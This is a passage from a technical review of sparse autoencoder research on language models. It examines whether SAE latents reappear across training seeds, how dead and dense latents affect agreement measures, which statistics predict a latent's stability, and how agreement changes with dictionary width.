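At $k = 256$, excluding latents below the 100-firing floor raises the stable share from 3.4% to about 16%, still far below the 66% at $k = 64$. Lim and colleagues conclude that dead latents explain only a limited part of the failure. Dead latents do lower the overall stable share substantially. Even if live latents had agreed as well as they did at $k = 64$, the drop in the live share alone would have cut the stable share to about 14%. But the failure also extends to the surviving latents, about five in six of which lack a match in at least one of the other two runs.

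Some live latents may still fail to match because their counterparts died, since a match requires a live counterpart in both of the other SAEs. If each run kept a different random fifth of the same set of latents, few live latents would match, even if the runs would have agreed perfectly with no dead latents.

A small set of surviving latents can still agree fairly well across seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* used the same layer of Pythia-70M and added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. About 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE with $k = 40$, close to the roughly 1,750 live latents in Lim and colleagues' $k = 256$ runs. The penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%, counting a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder matched. The gain was similar at every $k$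 tested, up to 320. The authors suspect that most of the gain comes from having a smaller working dictionary, but they didn't compare their SAEs with small ones trained without the penalty. Their baseline SAEs also agreed much less than Lim and colleagues' did at $k = 64$, even by decoder direction alone, so the training set-ups must differ in ways that affect agreement.

Lim and colleagues also checked whether a threshold of 0.7 was too strict for $k = 256$. They reset it for each $k$ to the 95th percentile of a chance distribution, which raised the share of matched latents at $k = 256$ from 1–4% to 13–15%. The corresponding share at the smaller values of $k$ was 66–84%.

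Agreement falls as $k$ rises even where few latents die. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the stable share fell from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$. The collapse at $k = 256$ is much steeper, perhaps because 256 is half the number of entries in Pythia-70M's activation vector. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of entries. A small set of latents may then reconstruct the vector so well that AuxK has little error left to train the others on. This would explain why latents die, and the extra freedom in how to combine 256 latents could explain the disagreement among those that still fire. Nobody has tested either explanation on these SAEs.

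The live latents at $k = 256$ fire on about 15% of tokens on average, far more often than those at $k = 64$, but they agree far less across seeds. A high firing frequency therefore doesn't indicate that a latent will reappear unless the latents being compared come from the same SAE or from SAEs trained in the same way.

### One encoder direction, many decoder directions

An early experiment shows that very rare latents can agree closely across seeds if one compares only their encoders. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. These were ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activation size, the usual design at the time, not TopK SAEs.

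About 60% of the latents in Nanda's first SAE formed a separate cluster, and each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. They had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine above 0.95 with the cluster's average. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired at once. But their decoder directions had little in common. Nanda then trained a second SAE with another seed, and the average encoder direction of its rare cluster had a cosine of 0.96 with that of the first.

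Nanda took the recurrence as a sign that the direction reflects something real about the language model, but he could not interpret the direction. Removing the cluster barely affected how well the SAE's output could replace the original activations. When he then forced the weights to be perpendicular to the shared direction, a new cluster of rarely firing latents formed around a different direction.

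A reader commenting on the post suggested a simpler explanation, that these latents are useless and still dying. The penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as seldom as possible, so many such latents may converge on an encoder direction for which almost none of the data makes them fire. Nothing pushes their decoders toward a common direction. Training on the same data with another seed would produce the same encoder direction, and if that direction were blocked, the latents could converge on another. This fits most of what Nanda saw. But dying latents should fire less and less often, and he found that their firing frequency drifted upward after about 1.6 billion tokens. He also reported a bug that let the lengths of the decoder vectors vary, which may have affected the results.

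For these SAEs, the result would depend on whether one compares encoders or decoders. If the second cluster is about as large as the first, comparing encoders alone would count more than half the dictionary as having reappeared, although the latents add quite different directions to the reconstruction. Comparing decoders would reject most of those matches, as would Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Encoders can therefore match merely because both latents avoid firing in the same way. TopK SAEs usually have no activation penalty, so the proposed explanation doesn't carry over to them directly. Even with the same penalty, Nanda later found truly dead latents and few very rare ones on a two-layer model, though he had also switched to the MLP's output.

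### How dead latents change a shared fraction

The shared fraction depends on whether its denominator includes dead latents. Suppose two SAEs each have 10,000 latents, 4,000 of them dead, and 3,000 of the live latents match. The shared fraction is 30% of all latents but 50% of live latents. Another pair of the same width has no dead latents and 4,000 matches, so its shared fraction is 40% either way. This second pair has the higher shared fraction if dead latents are included and the lower one if they are excluded.

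The live-only figure can also depend on which SAE's live latents are used as the denominator. If one SAE has 6,000 live latents and the other has 9,000, the same 3,000 matches are 50% of the first and 33% of the second.

PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so dead latents lower it unless one removes them first. If the 6,000 live pairs in the example have an average cosine of 0.75 and the dead pairs average 0.15, the chance level, PW-MCC is 0.51. The effect is negligible when few latents are dead. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the 121 latents missing from the frequency table would lower the average only from 0.831 to about 0.826, even if they matched no better than chance.

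Leaving out dead latents usually raises the shared fraction, but not always. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that, for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, the fraction rose from 12.5% of all latents to 22.5% of live ones in one setting and fell from 3.2% to 0.6% in another. The study counts a latent as live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, regardless of how often it fires. Because the fraction fell in the second setting, some of the latents left out there must match across seeds.

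If a study reports the share of dead latents along with both fractions, readers can distinguish dead latents from live ones that fail to reappear under another seed. This would be especially useful for results such as the jump in unstable latents in one wide Pythia dictionary, where mass death is a possible cause. Lim and colleagues exclude latents with fewer than 100 firings when they test how well frequency predicts stability, because otherwise a predictor could score well just by identifying dead latents.

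## Do very dense latents reappear?

Dense latents fire on a large share of tokens, usually defined as more than 10%. SAEs trained from different seeds seem to use them to cover the same few dimensions of the activation vector, but it is less clear whether the same individual latents reappear. The most direct evidence conflicts, and none of it is strong.

A TopK SAE can have only a limited number of dense latents. Since $k$ latents fire on each token, the firing frequencies of the whole dictionary add up to $k$, so fewer than $10k$ latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens. At $k = 64$, that is fewer than 640 of 16,384 latents. Real counts can be much lower. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 latents of one kind made up 20% of the dense latents in an SAE of about 16,000, which implies roughly 105 in total. Those 105 are less than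 1% of the dictionary but account for at least 10 of the firings on an average token.

### Why they looked like a fault

An SAE is meant to explain each activation vector with a few specific latents, and a latent that fires on a third of all text isn't very specific. It is also hard to label from examples of where it fires. EleutherAI, a research group, generated automatic explanations for more than 7,000 latents from two Pythia-160M SAEs and found that the latents that fired most had the lowest-scoring explanations. The group noted that this could be a weakness of its explanation method.

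Average interpretability scores can hide the problem, because a few dense latents hardly affect an average over thousands. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this point in a post on their SAE research and explored weighting each latent's score by its frequency instead. Another post, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, changed the training penalty to remove dense latents. A reader objected that these latents might be basis directions for a part of the activation space that the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve the interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model.

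### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues mostly studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens, and they used automated tests to identify six kinds of dense latent.

| Kind | What the latent tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
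| Context-binding | one of the main topics of the current text | when steering changes which topic a continuation fits, it changes to the intended one more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the predicted token | more than 20% of the encoder direction lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
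| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | this category predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
| PCA | the direction along which activations vary most | cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Sentence and paragraph position latents are common in the first ten layers, context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and alphabet latents become dense only at the end of the model. Some nullspace latents seem to help regulate how confident the model's prediction is. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of all dense latents, and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse signals.

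Context-binding latents would be especially hard to compare across seeds by their explanations. One latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino in one text and on healthcare in another. A language model judged steered continuations for this latent and its partner against example texts, and found 4% unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. Latents from two seeds could therefore have the same direction and still receive unrelated labels if the labels came from different texts.

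### Retraining without the dense subspace

If dense latents were a by-product of training, new ones should still form after their directions are removed from the activations. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B with TopK SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They took the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents, removed that part of every activation vector, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

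At both widths, the new SAEs learned far fewer dense latents when the dense subspace was missing than when the control subspace was. The number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 training steps and didn't fall with further training. The control matches the number of latents removed, but may not match the amount of variation removed from the activations. The result is still good evidence that dense latents come from a particular part of the model's activations.

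However, the experiment compares how many latents fire at each frequency and doesn't match latents in one SAE with latents in another. The team also compared dense subspaces, but between layers of the model, not between seeds. The experiment would give the same result even if every seed learned about 100 dense latents in the same subspace and no latent in one run was close to any latent in another.

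This could happen because the pressure toward sparsity does little to fix the directions of dense latents. Suppose two unrelated signals each appear on 1% of tokens and almost never together. An SAE with one latent aligned with each signal needs one firing whenever a signal appears. If it used two directions halfway between the signals instead, it would usually need both to reconstruct either one, so sparsity favors the aligned directions. But if both signals were present on every token, the SAE would need two firings per token with either pair of directions, and both pairs would reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the signals the model uses.

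Such a rotation can lower the match more when there are more dense signals. With two perpendicular signals, and latents in both directions along each, a rotated latent is always within 45 degrees of one of the originals. Its cosine with that original is therefore at least 0.707, just enough to pass the usual threshold. With four signals, the cosine with the closest original can be as low as 0.5, so two SAEs could span the same subspace and share none of these latents.

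The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* states in its abstract that the subspace of latents firing on more than 10% of tokens is robust to the seed, but that the latents themselves are not. This is the most direct statement available on whether dense latents reappear, though the abstract gives no figures for the result and no rule or threshold for matching latents across seeds.

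### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Dense latents often come in pairs whose directions are nearly opposite. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score, which compares latent $i$ with every other latent $j$ in the same SAE:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(a_i, a_j)$$

Here $w$ is an encoder direction and $a$ a decoder direction. The score is close to 1 if both cosines are close to −1. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found none. Most dense latents had a partner by this measure, particularly those firing on more than 30% of tokens, which mostly scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

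Gao and colleagues saw opposite pairs among the ten densest latents of their GPT-2 SAEs and suspected an optimization failure, in which the less dense latent cancels unwanted activations of the denser one. Cancelling would require both latents to fire on the same token, but according to the workshop abstract, most high-frequency latents never fire together with their opposites, so this explanation is unlikely for most pairs.

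A simpler explanation is that latent activations cannot be negative. If a signal varies above and below its average, one latent can add the upward part and another the downward part. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the optimal SAE for a single variable and finds that it has one latent if the variable is sparse and two opposite latents if it is dense. The paper connects this result to the observation that dense latents fire on at most half of tokens, though the top frequency bin of Song and colleagues extends to 59%.

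### How the sign of the cosine affects a match

Studies differ in whether they count latents with opposite directions as a match across seeds. PW-MCC ignores the sign, so a latent and its exact opposite match perfectly. Gerasimov and colleagues use the signed cosine, so this pair scores −1 and fails their 0.7 threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applies the same threshold to the absolute cosine, so the two studies may disagree about such a pair.

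Suppose two SAEs have two latents each, and let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions. The component along $u$ might increase with distance from the start of the text, and the component along $v$ might mark repeated phrases.

| Latents in seed A | Latents in seed B | Shared fraction, signed cosine ≥ 0.7 | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$, $-u$ | $u$, $-u$ | 100% | 1.00 |
| $u$, $v$ | $-u$, $v$ | 50% | 1.00 |
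| $u$, $-u$ | $u$, $v$ | 50% | 0.50 |

In the first row, both seeds have the full pair and both measures are perfect. But all four absolute cosines are 1, so the one-to-one rule can pair $u$ in seed A with $-u$ in seed B. This would not change the score, but the paired latents would have different explanations, because one fires late in the text and the other early.

The measures disagree in the second row, where each seed has only one latent for the line. A single latent can cover a signal's whole range along a line if the SAE's constant offset sits at one end of that range. If the signal ranges from −3 to 3 along $u$, one seed can start from −3 and add between 0 and 6 along $u$, while another starts from 3 and adds the same range along $-u$. Their reconstructions are identical, but each latent is largest on the tokens where the other is zero. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents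 whose decoder directions lie close to the line of the offset, but they didn't test whether any work this way.

In the third row, seed A covers the line with a pair of latents and the other seed covers it with a single latent. PW-MCC can match only one of the pair to that single latent, so it gives the same result as the signed rule. A nearest-neighbour rule on absolute cosines would match both, and seed A's shared fraction would be 100%.

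With 105 dense latents out of about 16,000, the choice of sign for those latents could change PW-MCC for the whole dictionary by less than 0.01. It could change a score for the dense latents alone much more, but the published studies don't report how often an SAE learns only one latent of a pair.

### How strong is the evidence that they reappear?

The best figure in favour comes from Song and colleagues, whose top frequency bin has 33 pairs with an average cosine of 0.964 and a standard deviation of 0.087. At least 30 of these pairs must match, meaning that their cosine is at least 0.7. Each pair below 0.7 would add at least 0.264² ≈ 0.07 to the sum of squared deviations, which is only about 33 × 0.087² = 0.25, so at most three pairs can be below 0.7.

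But the bin is a poor sample of dense latents. It starts at 2.7% of tokens, below the usual cut-off of 10%. Latents become much scarcer as frequency rises, from 3,548 in the bin below to 33 in this one, so most of the 33 probably fire on less than 10% of tokens. Pairs are sorted by the lower of their two frequencies, so the bin excludes any dense latent whose partner fires on less than 2.7% of tokens. The cosines are absolute values, so some of the 30 matches could be between latents that point in opposite directions.

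EleutherAI compared three SAEs and found that the latents that fired most often in one were shared with the other two. It did not report a separate count for latents that fired more than 10% of the time.

Gao and colleagues manually examined the densest latents in several SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which differed in width and other respects as well as seed. The two densest latents were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired increasingly toward the end of the text, and the other was active on about 35% and fired more toward the beginning. The third densest always marked the first token position, and a latent for repetition, active on about 20% of tokens, also recurred. This suggests that some very dense latents reappear individually, at least in what they respond to.

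Latents that respond to the same thing may still fail a cosine test. Sun and colleagues found a pair of PCA latents in SAEs of various widths and sparsities, each with a cosine above 0.75 to the direction of greatest variation. If two seeds each have such a latent at 0.75, and the rest of their directions are unrelated, the cosine between the latents is only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A threshold of 0.7 would reject this match, although a researcher comparing the two by hand would probably call them the same latent.

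The findings in favour may therefore be compatible with the workshop abstract. Song and colleagues' bin probably contains mostly moderately frequent latents, while Gao and colleagues examined only the few densest and judged them by what they respond to. Much of the disagreement between seeds could be among the other latents above 10%. High density also doesn't guarantee agreement, since some latents in the Pythia-70M SAEs at $k = 256$ fire frequently but match poorly across seeds.

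No published study appears to give a shared fraction or reappearance probability for dense latents alone. The 96 GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues would suit this measurement. A useful test would report signed and absolute matches separately, along with the overlap between the dense subspaces. Until someone runs this test, a match for a dense latent is better evidence that the second seed has a latent along the same line, possibly in the opposite direction, than that it has the same latent, unless the cosine is positive and both latents fire on the same tokens.

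## How well does frequency predict agreement for a single latent?

Firing frequency is a weak predictor of whether a particular latent will reappear, even if the two are related on average. Several other statistics from the same training run are much better predictors.

### How much similarity varies within a frequency bin

Song and colleagues' frequency bins suggest that frequency predicts agreement only weakly for a single latent. In the middle bin, which holds 62% of the latents, cosine similarity averages 0.837 with a standard deviation of 0.209. The average in the next bin up is only 0.05 higher. The difference in average similarity between any two neighbouring bins is smaller than the standard deviation within either bin.

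The variance of similarity over all the latents has two parts, one from differences between the bin averages and one from the spread inside each bin. If bin $b$ has $n_b$ latents with mean $m_b$ and standard deviation $s_b$, and $m$ is the overall mean, then the bins account for this share of the variance:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,(m_b - m)^2}{\sum_b n_b\,(m_b - m)^2 + \sum_b n_b\,s_b^2}$$

The overall mean is 0.831, which gives the following terms.

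| Firings per million tokens | Latents | $m_b - m$ | Between bins, $n_b(m_b-m)^2$ | Within bins, $n_b s_b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | −0.317 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | −0.089 | 20.1 | 221.2 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | +0.006 | 0.4 | 437.4 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | +0.057 | 11.5 | 87.5 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | +0.133 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 16,263 | | 45.4 | 756.3 |

The share is 45.4 / 801.7, or about 6%. The typical error would be 0.222 if we guessed the overall mean for every latent, and 0.216 if we guessed the mean of the latent's bin.

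The five bins are too wide to show any trend within a bin, but finer bins would probably not change the result much. If similarity rose within bins at the same rate as between them, the share explained by frequency would be about 7%. However, the team sorted each pair by the lower of its two frequencies, which steepens the trend, so a latent's own frequency may explain less than 6%.

Nearly three quarters of the between-bin total comes from the two rarest bins, which hold 16% of the latents. If we leave them out, the share falls to 1.4%. For a latent that fires more than about 54 times per million tokens, frequency is almost useless for predicting how similar its partner will be.

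### Scoring a predictor with AUROC

Similarity tends to be either high or low, so it is often more useful to predict whether a latent will have a match. Lim and colleagues do this and evaluate their predictions with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half.

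Suppose three stable latents fire 200, 900 and 2,000 times per million tokens, and two unstable ones fire 100 and 1,000 times. The stable latent fires more often in four of the six possible pairs of a stable and an unstable latent, so frequency has an AUROC of 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

AUROC depends only on how the latents are ranked, so it is the same for frequency and its logarithm. It also doesn't depend on the share of latents that are stable. This is useful here because about 76% of the latents are stable, so a predictor could reach 76% accuracy by calling every latent stable.

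### Six statistics from one training run

The main test uses the three Pythia-70M SAEs with $k = 64$, trained on activations after layer 3. One SAE serves as the anchor. An anchor latent again counts as stable if it has a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it has a match in neither. Lim and colleagues drop latents with only one match and those that fire fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million held-out tokens.

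They then measure six statistics for each latent using the anchor alone. One of these is neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \cos(a_i, a_j)$$

Crowding needs only the decoder weights, whereas frequency requires running the SAE on text. A logistic regression combines the statistics into a probability that the latent is stable:

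$$P(\text{stable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_6 x_6)}}$$

Each $x$ is one statistic, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The team fitted the weights $\beta$ on four fifths of the latents, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had scored every latent. As a check, it shuffled the labels 1,000 times and got an average AUROC of 0.500.

The table gives the AUROC of each statistic alone and the loss when the regression uses only the other five. All figures are averages over the three possible anchors.

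| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | average cosine to the ten nearest latents | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | rise in squared error if the latent is zeroed, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | average size of the activation when the latent fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | length of the encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.009 |
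| Firing frequency | share of tokens on which the latent fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | constant offset in the latent's score | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| All six | | 0.869 | |

Frequency alone predicts agreement weakly, though better than chance, and it adds nothing to the other five statistics. It also adds almost nothing to crowding alone, since the two together score 0.818. Reconstruction contribution also adds little to the other statistics, but it predicts well alone. It scores 0.802 by itself, and dropping it lowers the combined score by only 0.002, presumably because mean activation and crowding already carry most of the same information.

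If a test set had equal numbers of stable and unstable latents, and the two groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, guessing would classify 50% of latents correctly. The best cut-off would classify 58% correctly at an AUROC of 0.610, 74% at 0.816 and 79% at 0.869.

With $k = 128$, frequency alone scores 0.678, its highest in the team's main settings, while all six statistics together score 0.863. With $k = 256$, where most latents are dead, the scores are 0.599 and 0.708.

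Gerasimov and colleagues also predict stability from one SAE, but they use a logistic regression on the whole decoder vector. On GPT-2 it finds unstable latents with an F1 score of 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cut-off for calling a latent unstable. F1 combines the share of unstable latents found with the share of flagged latents that are unstable. Calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2 or less. A regression fitted on one seed works nearly as well on another, so unstable latents tend to lie in the same part of the space in each run. But the regression applies only to the layer and model it was fitted on, while crowding and the other five statistics can be computed for any model.

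### Is crowding a by-product of the matching rule?

Crowding and the stability label could be related simply because both come from cosines between decoder directions. A latent in a crowded part of the space might clear the 0.7 threshold because many directions in the other dictionary happen to lie nearby, even if the other SAE didn't learn the same latent.

Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the other dictionary, as in their check of the 0.7 threshold. No pair reaches 0.7 after the rotation, so they labelled the latents with the highest cosines to the rotated dictionary as stable, using the same number of stable latents as in the real data. Crowding predicted these artificial labels with an AUROC of 0.501. Crowded latents therefore don't get closer matches from an unrelated dictionary with the same geometry.

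The rotation can't rule out that a crowded latent matches a neighbour of its true counterpart in a region that both SAEs use, so the team also compared activations. Matched latents agree most closely in crowded regions, where mistaken matches should be most likely. Their median correlation is 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the stable latents and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. The median correlation between a latent and its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, or a random latent of similar frequency, is at most 0.03. When the researchers also required a correlation of at least 0.5 with the matches in both other seeds, the six-statistic AUROC was 0.872, almost unchanged.

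Lim and colleagues also split the latents into ten groups by firing frequency. Crowding predicted stability about equally well in each group, so it isn't just a proxy for frequency.

They found that latents in crowded regions tend to be more stable across seeds. They had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region seemed to leave room for different choices. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that get many latents in every run, and that isolated latents may be accidents of initialization. The experiments don't test this explanation.

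Stable latents are more crowded than unstable ones, yet on GPT-2 they occupy more dimensions as a group. Both can be true because crowding depends only on a latent's close neighbours, so stable latents could form tight clusters that are spread widely overall. For example, ten thousand directions grouped into a thousand tight clusters can cover more than 600 dimensions, while a thousand directions spread evenly over 450 dimensions have no close neighbours.

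### Other models

The results hold up well on larger Pythia models and less well on GPT-2. The last column of the table uses a regression fitted only on Pythia-70M, with the statistics rescaled to the new model. All SAEs have $k = 64$ and 16 latents per entry of the activation vector.

| Model | Training tokens | Frequency alone | Six statistics, fitted on this model | Six statistics, fitted on Pythia-70M |
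|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 billion | 0.571 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| Pythia-410M | 500 million | 0.556 | 0.831 | 0.819 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 million | 0.494 | 0.823 | 0.772 |

On GPT-2 small, frequency predicts agreement no better than chance, scoring 0.492 with the anchor used for the single-anchor results. The regression learns the direction of the relationship from the data, so a consistent trend in either direction would normally score above 0.5. A score slightly below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that frequent latents are less stable. Crowding is again the best single statistic, but its score of 0.698 is clearly lower than on Pythia-70M.

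The regression transfers much less well between model families without rescaling. When the team kept the means and standard deviations from Pythia-70M, the score on GPT-2 fell to 0.414. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so it outweighs the other five statistics. Part of the difference probably comes from the first token of each text, which the team kept in the data. Its activation vector is 34 times the median length in GPT-2 and 9 times in Pythia-70M.

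A regression fitted on one seed also works on another seed of the same model, scoring within 0.0013 of one fitted on that second seed. It transfers much less well from early to late training: a regression fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.937 at that point but only 0.697 after a billion. Only 15% of the labelled latents were stable at the early point, compared with 76% at the end, so regressions fitted at the two points separate quite different groups. It is therefore worth checking that an SAE had a similar amount of training before applying the published weights to it.

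### Was the test fair to frequency?

Frequency predicts agreement best among the rarest latents, and the 100-firing floor removes many of them. The floor equals 76 firings per million tokens, which is higher than any frequency in Song and colleagues' two weakest bins.

The table from Song and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much such a cut lowers the AUROC of frequency. Suppose that each pair is either a close match with a cosine of 0.91 or an unrelated pair with a cosine of 0.35. The bin averages then imply that close matches make up 29% of pairs in the rarest bin, 70% in the next, then 87%, 96% and 100% (capped, because the last average is above 0.91). Frequency would have an AUROC of about 0.67 across all five bins and 0.59 without the two rarest. These figures are close to what Lim and colleagues measured on the Pythia models, so the two teams' results agree better than their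 conclusions suggest.

But the floor removes far fewer latents from the Pythia-70M SAEs than it would from Song and colleagues' SAEs, because the average latent fires more than six times as often. At $k = 64$, only 2.7% of latents, or about 220, fall below it. The published percentages imply that about 1,660 of the remaining latents are unstable. If all 220 were unstable too, each would rank below every stable latent, and the AUROC of frequency would rise to

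$$\frac{1{,}660 \times 0.610 + 220 \times 1}{1{,}880} \approx 0.66$$

This is the highest value possible after accounting for the floor, and it is still far below the 0.816 for crowding. The same calculation for GPT-2 small gives at most 0.55.

The labels also leave out many latents that reappear in some seeds but not others. On both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, about a fifth of the dictionary received no label or fell below the floor, mostly because the latent had a match in only one of the two other seeds. Dropping these borderline cases probably makes every predictor look better than it would on a random latent. The omission is unlikely to have put frequency at a particular disadvantage, since on Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs the latents between the two extremes fire nearly as often as the stable ones.

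The labels are also coarse, since they rest on only two other seeds. To test the effect of this, Lim and colleagues trained five SAEs for 500 million tokens. When they kept only latents that matched in all four other seeds or in none, crowding's AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.857, and the gain of all six statistics over frequency alone rose from 0.265 to 0.291. So better labels seem to increase frequency's disadvantage.

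A more serious limitation is that the regression puts a single weight on log frequency, so the predicted probability can only rise or only fall as frequency increases. Paulo and Belrose found a relationship on Pythia-160M that does both, and this kind of regression could miss it completely. Suppose a dictionary has three equal groups of latents with low, medium and high frequency, of which 50%, 90% and 50% are stable, respectively. Ranking the latents by frequency gives an AUROC of exactly 0.50, while ranking the middle group first gives 0.69.

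The 0.610 may therefore understate how well frequency predicts agreement, and the chance-level result on GPT-2 rules out only a consistent rise or fall in agreement as frequency increases. A simple test would be to add a squared term or give each tenth of the frequency range its own weight. Lim and colleagues report neither test, nor the share of stable latents at each frequency.

The GPT-2 result is also hard to reconcile with the averages from Gerasimov and colleagues, whose stable GPT-2 latents fire 2.4 times as often as unstable ones. This may be partly because very frequent latents have a large effect on an average, while AUROC depends only on which of two latents fires more often. The studies also define unstable latents differently. Lim and colleagues' unstable group is about 22% of the dictionary and includes some latents that would match in many other seeds, while Gerasimov and colleagues'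 stricter cut-off selects only 10%. Frequency may identify the least reproducible latents without separating the broader unstable group from the stable one. The studies also used different layers, widths and training text. An AUROC for frequency on the 96 GPT-2 SAEs would show which of these differences matters, but Gerasimov and colleagues report only averages and a plot.

### Removing stable and unstable latents

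If unstable latents differed from stable ones only in how often they fire, removing enough of them to make up for their lower frequency should worsen the SAE's reconstruction just as much as removing stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. They set the activations of $N$ randomly chosen stable latents to zero after encoding and measured how much of the variance in the activation vectors the SAE could still reconstruct. They then did the same with $4N$ unstable latents, and repeated the procedure ten times for each $N$.

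The test removes four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than compensates for the stable latents' higher firing frequency. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the $4N$ unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as the $N$ stable ones. The dictionary has roughly 1,600 unstable latents, so $N$ can't go much above 400. At that point, the test compares removing every unstable latent (about 2.9 firings per token) with removing 400 stable latents (about 1.8 firings per token).

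Even so, removing the unstable latents changed the reconstruction only slightly, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more harm. The team saw the same pattern in next-token prediction when it put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2. It also tried rescaling each damaged reconstruction to its original length. The paper plots the results as curves but doesn't include a table of effect sizes.

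The likely reason is that stable latents fire more strongly. If $r$ is the error before removal, and the latent has activation $z$ and a decoder direction $a$ of length 1, then removing it changes the squared error to

$$\lVert r + z\,a\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 + 2z\,(a \cdot r) + z^2$$

The middle term averages close to zero once training has converged, so removing a latent adds roughly $z^2$ to the squared reconstruction error each time it would have fired. If it fires twice as strongly, removing it adds about four times as much error. Very high average activations are more common among the stable GPT-2 latents. On Pythia-70M, mean activation and reconstruction contribution predict stability far better than frequency does.

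The test didn't match the two groups on activation strength, so it can't show whether stable latents matter more than equally strong unstable ones. But most of the difference between the groups remains after correcting for frequency.

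## Do wider dictionaries agree less?

Wider dictionaries usually agree less, if agreement means the share of latents that reappear under another seed. That share is far higher in dictionaries of a few hundred latents than in dictionaries of tens of thousands. Between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, it often drops only slightly, and on some layers it rises. But the number of latents that reappear grows with width in both studies that report enough data to calculate it.

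### From 15 latents to 32,768

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs of several widths on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M and kept everything else the same. The shared fraction fell as the dictionaries grew. The average cosine similarity of paired latents fell too, so the trend doesn't depend on the 0.7 threshold. They plot both trends but don't tabulate them.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives exact figures for a different kind of model, gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 entries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts. At three widths, they trained a second SAE with another seed, paired the latents one-to-one by decoder direction, and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

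| Width | $k$ | Latents with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share falls by about 5 points over the first eightfold increase in width and by about 33 points over the second. Part of the second drop could come from $k$, which doubles between the last two rows. On GPT-2, doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 at a fixed width lowered the stable share by about 10 points. If the effect is similar here, more than 20 points of the second drop would still be due to width.

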